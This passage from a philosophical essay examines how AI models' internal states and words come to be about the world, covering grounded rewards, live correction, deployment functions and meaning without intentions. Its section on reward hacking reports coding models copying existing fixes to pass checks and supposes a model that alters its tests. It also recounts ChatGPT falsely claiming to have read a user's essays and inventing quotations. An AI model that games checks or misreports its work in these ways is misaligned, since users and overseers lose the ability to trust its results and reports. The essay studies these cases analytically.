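David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want much more training to work this way. They object to what they call human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. They propose "grounded rewards", which come from the results of acting on the answer. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam scores.

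Silver and Sutton argue that a model rewarded by experts cannot learn a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate, and that it may also inherit their mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each view by making predictions and observing what happened, and Silver and Sutton argue that machines must do the same.

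The proposal still allows human feedback, as long as the judgement comes after the consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, and this counts as a grounded reward, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe does not.

One objection is that people still choose what to measure. Exam results measure a student's Spanish only roughly, and a tutor could raise them by teaching exam technique. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a network choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal, and adjusting the network when users are dissatisfied. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this doesn't help if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to behave badly.

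Byrnes's argument about the goals such agents would have is a serious one about safety, but a weaker one against grounding. A thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature even though someone had to decide to put it there. Similarly, the choice of reward affects which part of the world a model's states come to be about. A poor choice may make them about exam technique instead of Spanish, but they would still be about something outside the text.

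### Passing the check without doing the task

Models also learn to earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls this the common failure in training agents. In Xiaomi's software tasks, some models found an existing repair and copied it instead of working one out from the bug report. The researchers removed traces of the solutions, restricted network access and had another agent search for remaining loopholes. That agent repeatedly found more, including some that the models had never used in training.

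A copied repair works, so the reward still depended on what the program did. States that track whether code runs correctly could keep their function. But the reward no longer favoured states that track what had caused the bug, because a model could succeed without finding the cause. If a model could alter the tests, the reward would no longer depend even on whether the code worked.

A loophole's effect on content depends on whether training has rewarded its use. In a discussion below his essay, Byrnes imagines an agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a red button. A wire runs from the button to the computer, and the agent could get the same reward by short-circuiting it. Byrnes expects the agent to come to want the button pressed, because that has preceded the reward, and to pursue short-circuiting the wire only after trying it.

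The same reasoning applies to theories that rely on history. If every repair rewarded in training actually worked, the model's past successes depended on working repairs, even if the check had a loophole that no attempt used. Once training has rewarded attempts that used the loophole, the successes have only passing the check in common. A record of what the model did during training is therefore more useful than a list of what it could have done.

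Exploiting a check can require a model to represent its environment accurately. To copy a repair, for example, the model has to find the right files and recognise which change matters. Its states may then be well grounded in facts about the computer, even though its report that it has "diagnosed the fault" is false.

### Using a tool and learning from its results

A model can learn from a tool's results without being able to use the tool. DeepSeek's program ran the model's code and rewarded the model when the code passed its tests, but the finished model could not use a calculator or search engine. Conversely, if developers connect a calculator to a model without further training, the model may use it well, but the calculator's answers have not shaped the model's states. Similarly, PaLM helped choose actions for SayCan's robot but was not trained on the results.

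In *OpenWebRL*, the model used the browser and learned from the outcome. Training changed the probabilities of the model's own outputs, not its predictions of what the website would return, but those outputs depended on what the website had returned. Training could preserve an internal state that responds to an "out of stock" message because that state led the agent to look elsewhere and complete the task. On a theory like Shea's, this helps make the state about whether the item is in stock, provided the judge rewarded real purchases often enough.

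Silver and Sutton describe a general shift in this direction, with models first learning to use tools mainly from human examples and later increasingly from the results of running code. Sometimes training covers only part of the process. *FutureWorld* points out that Turtel's model was given headlines and never learned to search for news. Its rewards could shape how it interpreted evidence, but not how it chose what to look for.

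### Inherited and live correction

Even if training has securely connected a model's states with the world, the model may have no way to detect that something has since changed. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that theories of grounding leave this problem open.

Texts about chemistry reflect centuries of measuring, finding errors and correcting them. A model trained on them inherits some of the results, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. This is valuable only if the corrections were meant to make the texts more accurate. Propaganda also leaves lasting patterns in text, but propagandists corrected it mainly to make it more persuasive. Live answerability requires that a new error can affect what the system produces now.

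Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it from a calibrated instrument's reading, and a language model may produce it because such reports usually contain numbers like this. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, only the laboratory's sentence would have been different.

To find and repair a fresh error, a system needs five things:

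- information about the relevant fact has to reach it;
- it must be able to detect a mismatch;
- the check must not simply repeat the original mistake;
- the mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs changing;
- the system must be able to make the change in time.

If a thermometer's monitor correctly detects drift but everyone ignores its alerts, the first four conditions hold but the last does not.

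Automatically checked rewards can meet all five conditions during training, when the test program detects an error and training changes the model. This correction stops when training ends. Earlier corrections remain in the model's parameters, and they are better than corrections aimed at approval, but they are now part of what the model inherits from training. A model that learned arithmetic from an automatic checker has no checker when it answers a customer, unless someone supplies one. By this standard, even Turtel's forecaster is cut off from events after training.

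Reynolds's account predicts that each kind of aid will help mainly with tasks that need what it provides.

| Aid | Where it should help most | What it should leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several answers from the same model | Inconsistent reasoning | Facts the model has no access to |
| Training on human preferences | Conversation | Accuracy where raters lack evidence |
| Searching documents | Recent or well-documented facts | New measurements and experiments |
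| Calculators and running code | Calculation, and work that test results can guide | Tasks where the model picks the wrong tool or the test is a poor proxy |
| Images | Recognising objects | Precise measurement |
| Expert review or practical results | Errors that show up quickly and clearly | Errors that nobody competent checks |

To test this, he proposes giving a medical model two sets of questions, one with answers in published guidelines and one that requires a measurement from the patient. Document search should help with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If document search alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against his view.

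He acknowledges that a simpler theory also predicts that an aid helps when it supplies the missing information. He therefore proposes a second test with two checkers that have the same information and are equally accurate on their own. One tends to make the same mistakes as the model, and the other makes different ones. He predicts that the second checker will correct more errors, while a theory that considers only the information supplied would predict no difference. Both tests are still proposals, but researchers could run them on existing models.

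I think Reynolds is right that live correction and content are separate. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it even if the frog cannot find out. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone relying on a chatbot's answer about yesterday's events.

### Which part of an agent has the content

Most of the theories discussed so far assign content to states inside a single animal or network. A modern agent may combine a language model with stored notes, a search engine and a program that passes messages between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content then belongs to the original model, a part that makes plans, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time.

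Suppose a language model agent sends out parcels for a small firm. In March, a customer writes that she has moved to Leeds, and the model saves a note of this. In October, the model loads the note in a new session and prints a label. The model's parameters contain nothing about this customer, so the note is the best candidate for a state about her address.

Millikan's theory can explain how a note in a file could have such content. One session writes the note and a later session uses it, and parcels arrive only if the address is right. If the developers trained the model on tasks that required it to save notes and use them later, this training fitted its way of writing notes to its way of using them. The training need not have included this customer, just as Hill's agents could learn a new use of "dax" without a new reward. If the developers added the memory only after training, the note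 is an ordinary English sentence, and its content has to be explained by English or by the model's earlier training.

A calculator in the same system has a different history, because engineers built it to add numbers. Rewarding the agent for delivered parcels would change the model but not the calculator. Each part may therefore get its content from its own history, as in SayCan. The model can learn to rely on the calculator's answers without being the source of their content.

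The ability to correct mistakes may belong to the whole system. Reynolds attributes it to the "arrangement", which includes the model and any records, tools or human reviewers that can affect the output in question. If the customer moves again and a returned parcel leads the agent to update its note, the arrangement has corrected the error without any change to the model. Neither the model nor the note could have done this alone.

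Replacing one part at a time would help to show what each part does. Changing "Leeds" to "York" in the note should change the next label. If another company's model then read the same file and also sent the parcel to York, the label would still depend on the note even after the model that wrote it had been replaced.

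## Objections from designers' purposes, intentions and lived experience

In the cases so far, a state's content has depended on its history, above all on what it did that training favoured. Some philosophers reject this focus on training history because an AI system is an artefact that people build and use for their own purposes. Others hold that words have meaning only if a speaker intends something by them, or that grounding requires a living creature to which things matter. If any of these views is right, better feedback alone will not give a machine's words and states their content.

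### Functions that come from use

When Iwan Williams discussed the model that still answers "Warsaw", he decided what it was getting wrong by asking which results its training had reinforced. He has since proposed an alternative in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk listed for 2 July in the conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). An etiological function is one that a thing has because of its history, as with selected functions. Williams argues that content in AI systems depends instead on "deployment functions", which come partly from people's intentions.

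A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. Whatever a part of the system does to help with this is that part's function. If a state helps by carrying information about rivers, then its function is to carry that information, and it misrepresents when it fails to.

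The parts of a neural network emerge in training, and developers mostly do not know what each part does. Hurshman (2024) therefore denies that anyone's intentions give these parts functions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them. Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures resistant to fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that was how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

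The example makes it plausible that people can give a part a function without knowing that the part exists. But it is less useful for distinguishing the two accounts. If Roman builders kept the recipe because walls made with it lasted, the minerals also have a selected function, much as a heart does. The accounts differ only when people use something for a purpose that had no role in producing it.

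A company might do this by using a pre-trained model, with no further training, to answer customers' questions. Suppose again that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the model still answers "Warsaw". If its training gave it only the function of predicting text, it has made no mistake. On Williams's account, however, the deployed system has the function of answering questions correctly. If the state behind the answer had been helping the model do so by carrying information about Poland's capital, that state now misrepresents Poland, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

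The accounts also disagree about SayCan. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that the robot added no grounding to PaLM, because the results of its actions never changed the language model. But the operators used PaLM to get the robot to fetch sponges, so on the deployment account, a state in PaLM that helped by carrying information about sponges had the function of carrying that information from the first day of use.

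If a model's content depends on how it is used, that content can change easily. Suppose a linguist uses the same copy of the company's model to measure how common various phrases are. When a customer and the linguist enter the same words, the model performs the same calculation, but its state may be about Poland for the customer and about people's writing for the linguist. Butlin would say that the company's use cannot determine the model's content because it did nothing to shape the model, just as standing on a chair to change a light bulb does nothing to shape the chair.

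Williams answers that a theory of content should suit the explanations people want. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, attribute representations to a model to predict its failures, reduce bad behaviour and make it more useful. They usually want to know how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from what training favoured. Williams concludes that deployment functions fit their work better.

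This is convincing for explanations of success, but less so for failures caused by training. Suppose that training rewarded a coding model for altering its tests, and that one of the model's states tracks whether the tests can be altered. Nobody deploys the model to alter tests, so unless the state also helps with some legitimate task, it has no deployment function and the account gives it no content. But a researcher trying to predict when the model will cheat would want to say that the state represents whether the tests can be altered. The training history supports this, because the model earned its reward by tracking that fact.

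Deployment functions also depend on minds that already have content, which is why Shea excluded design as an original source of content. This dependence may not matter to an engineer, but an appeal to people's purposes does not answer Harnad's question of how a system's symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on the meanings in people's heads.

### Words without a speaker's intentions

Designers' purposes might also give meaning to a chatbot's words. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) denies that a language model's uses of names belong to the chains of communication through which people pass on names. It argues that the model's outputs can still be true or false, because its programmers designed it to produce true sentences that answer people's questions.

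Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces it itself has the right intentions and other attitudes. They conclude that language models' outputs mean nothing, because the models have no such attitudes.

To support the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks the object is the flying animal, but her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has nevertheless said something false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though the situation strongly suggests another reading. Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her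 red glasses" leaves open who was wearing the glasses and whose they were.

Although this might show only that intentions settle ambiguities, Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because a mark has no meaning by itself and countless conventions could have given it one. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so something must determine which convention a speaker is following. They call this an implicit intention, because the speaker need not think about it. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and whichever leads her to say "bat" determines what she means by it.

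Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It receives text as numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. Training teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token. People can still learn from its outputs because they supply a meaning themselves. If an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand, a passer-by might read it as being about an animal, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz meaning".

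Their account of the model is open to question. "Bat" gets the same vector whenever it enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so its internal state can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's features for one U.S. state with those for another, the capital it named changed to match. This resembles an implicit intention, since the word Claude produced depended on which features were active. Training has also changed, and some of it now rewards correct answers or working programs rather than prediction of the next token in a text.

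Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Claude's features for Texas are not about Texas, but they would need to argue for this rather than assume it, because whether such features are about anything is the question of grounding.

Attah (2025) also argues that no one has shown that models lack communicative intentions. In Attah's view, the claim that they lack them relies on strong assumptions about linguistic competence, inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice, which the evidence has since undermined. Without those assumptions, comparing language models with human minds gives no good reason to deny that models have such intentions.

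Other philosophers argue that a word can refer without intentions. Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) begins with Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke, who rejected the idea that a name refers to whatever fits a description. Kripke proposed instead that a name refers to its bearer through a history of use. Steffen Koch uses a causal theory inspired by Kripke's to argue against the view that language models are mere "stochastic parrots".

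An example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen shows why this history might be enough. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads, on an unreliable website, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Her only belief about Peano is wrong, but she still refers to him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. A language model also picks up names from people's texts, so it might refer in the same way.

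Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Kripke required an intention to keep using the name for the same person. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark no longer uses it for the emperor. They also discuss Pepp's view alongside the analogy that a model's output gets its meaning from earlier texts, as a photocopy does. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. They reply that the copy is meaningful only because copying preserves the original's meaning. A language model, they argue, responds only to statistical patterns in text. If English words had formed the same patterns but meant different things, the model would probably have learned the same parameters and produced the same outputs.

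They add a harder case, the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. If the name refers to whoever was its main source in the training data, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score may be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. This is a good objection to a rule based only on the training data. But the chatbot presumably got the score from the customer's record, and a causal theory can include that more recent source.

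Stone and Stojnić (2026) give the reply that assumes least about the model, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that social conventions and the mechanisms of language production can make a sentence meaningful whether or not its producer has a mind. Even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It called one of them "stunning" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Criticising these answers as false seems to require that the words have their ordinary meanings.

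Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the answers are false only under the meaning Guinzburg supplied. That is consistent, but then an ordinary complaint about a false answer depends on a pretence that few users would recognise. Their first step also seems too strong for simpler signals. The players with urns intended nothing, yet success gave their signals a use, which made mistaken uses possible. One could limit the requirement to human languages, where the same mark can be used under many conventions.

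Whether words need intentions is partly separate from whether training can ground internal states. A frog's detector may represent something even though the frog does not intend to communicate. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the conventions of English make a chatbot's word "Madrid" refer to Madrid, with or without feedback.

### Encounters that matter to an organism

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that minds without language are directed at the world but have no content. A frog's strike is directed at a fly, and it can miss, but no state of the frog represents that a fly is there. On their view, states that can be true or false arise only when creatures take part in the social practices of language.

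On this view, training might direct a robot's movements at a shirt, and the robot might drop the shirt, but that would not make any of its states false. A defender of content can reply that failures sometimes have a common cause best described as an error. Ripley, the robot that kept a record of the objects on a table, used that record both to reach for things and to work out how the table looked from the speaker's side. If it recorded a ball in the wrong place, it would go wrong at both tasks in related ways. One false record explains this better than two unrelated faults would. The reply is weaker for a frog's detector that does little except trigger a strike.

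Cojocariu builds on Hutto and Myin's view. A cat hunting a mouse is already connected with the mouse, and a child is connected with dogs before she knows the word, because she has met particular dogs, from her own perspective, with fear or delight. The word "dog" first becomes part of these encounters. Later she also uses it in sentences such as "Dogs are mammals", where it connects mainly with other words. Cojocariu thinks reference consists in coordinating the two uses, and that a learner cannot acquire them in the opposite order. A language model learns the connections between words first, so on this view later fine-tuning cannot give its words reference.

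From his complaint that a chatbot is connected to the world through its raters, Cojocariu also concludes that teleosemantics always required a creature in direct contact with what its states are about. Selection acts on an animal through the animal's own contact with the world, with its own needs as the standard and its life at risk, but it acts on a chatbot only through text. On his view, nobody had to state the requirement because every animal meets it.

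That last point also weakens Cojocariu's argument. In animals, contact with the world, a standard of their own and a risk of death occur together, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun, so observing only animals cannot show which of them grounding requires. He needs a separate reason to think it requires all three.

A robot that learns from its own failures helps to separate these objections. Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 practised folding real shirts, and its later training depended partly on how each attempt turned out. This largely answers the objection that selection works only on text. People still set the standard of success by labelling the attempts. A sensor could replace them for some tasks, but people would still have chosen what it measured.

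The robot also did not learn much like a child, because its designers collected hundreds of attempts before each round of training. Cojocariu holds that adding a camera to a model trained on large batches of data does not help, because the system must learn through a series of encounters from one position. Engineers could build a robot that learns after each attempt, from its own body and camera. That would meet the part of his requirement about the order and place of learning.

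The robot would still not need folded shirts to survive. A designer could give failure worse consequences by making the robot find its own charger, so that a mistake left it unable to move. But a flat battery need not matter to the robot as hunger matters to a cat. If mattering requires feeling, Cojocariu's objection is largely about consciousness, and better feedback alone would not answer it. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly separate the question of content from that of consciousness, holding that a system can have states with content without being conscious or having a mind.

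Hutto and Myin would be harder to satisfy, because they think content begins with the social use of language. Even if they accepted that the robot was directed at the shirt, its practice would not have brought it into that social use.

### Content that matches no human concept

All three objections start from something familiar, whether a human purpose, a speaker's intention or an animal's experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a network's states may be unfamiliar. Networks learn from unusual data and succeed by unusual standards, so they may group things in ways that people do not, even when trained on human text.

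The networks that played games with pictures are a modest example. They seemed to use their symbols to compare some low-level property of two images, so an observer who translated each symbol as the name of an animal or object would have described the code wrongly.

A state that fits no familiar word would not be enough to make a convincing case. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that carry content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states.

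Suppose a warehouse robot has a state that becomes active in front of wet bottles, waxed cheeses and some plastic bags, but fits neither "heavy" nor "fragile". After many tests, researchers propose that it represents things that will slip if the robot lifts them at its usual speed. They could test new objects, including a wet bottle and a dry one, to see whether the state follows slipperiness rather than the kind of object. They could also activate the state in front of a dry bottle. If the robot then lifted the bottle more slowly, the state would be guiding its behaviour. If the state stayed inactive in front of something that then slipped, the robot would have made a mistake.

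People have no single word for this category, but they can describe it in a sentence. A stranger state might have no short description. Researchers could still write a program that uses measurements of an object to predict when the state will be active and what the robot will do. If its predictions were better than those based on any human concept, including for new kinds of object, that would be evidence that the robot sorts things in its own way.

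Researchers could explain away every error by broadening what a state is said to represent. If a state responds to cats and sometimes to small foxes, they could say that it represents "a cat or a small fox" and is never wrong. To justify the broader category, they would have to show that including foxes helped the system succeed, for example because the same action worked for both animals. If responding to foxes only ever caused failures, the state more plausibly represents cats, and its responses to foxes are errors.

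*Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* separates the question of whether an AI could have non-human contents from whether different kinds of facts could determine those contents. Williams's deployment functions would be an example of the second, since a machine's content would depend on its users in a way that a frog's does not. They also allow for unfamiliar contents. The Romans used their concrete for an ordinary purpose, but its minerals did something they could not have conceived of. Part of a network might likewise serve a familiar task by tracking something its users have no concept of. Rosa Cao's keynote at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems* (2026) had both ideas in its title, "Alien meanings and functions without history".

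Researchers could test this further by training several networks on the warehouse task from different random starting values. If only one grouped wet bottles with waxed cheeses, the grouping might be an accident of how that network developed. If most did, and performed worse when researchers disabled the state, the task probably favours the category, even if people have never needed it.
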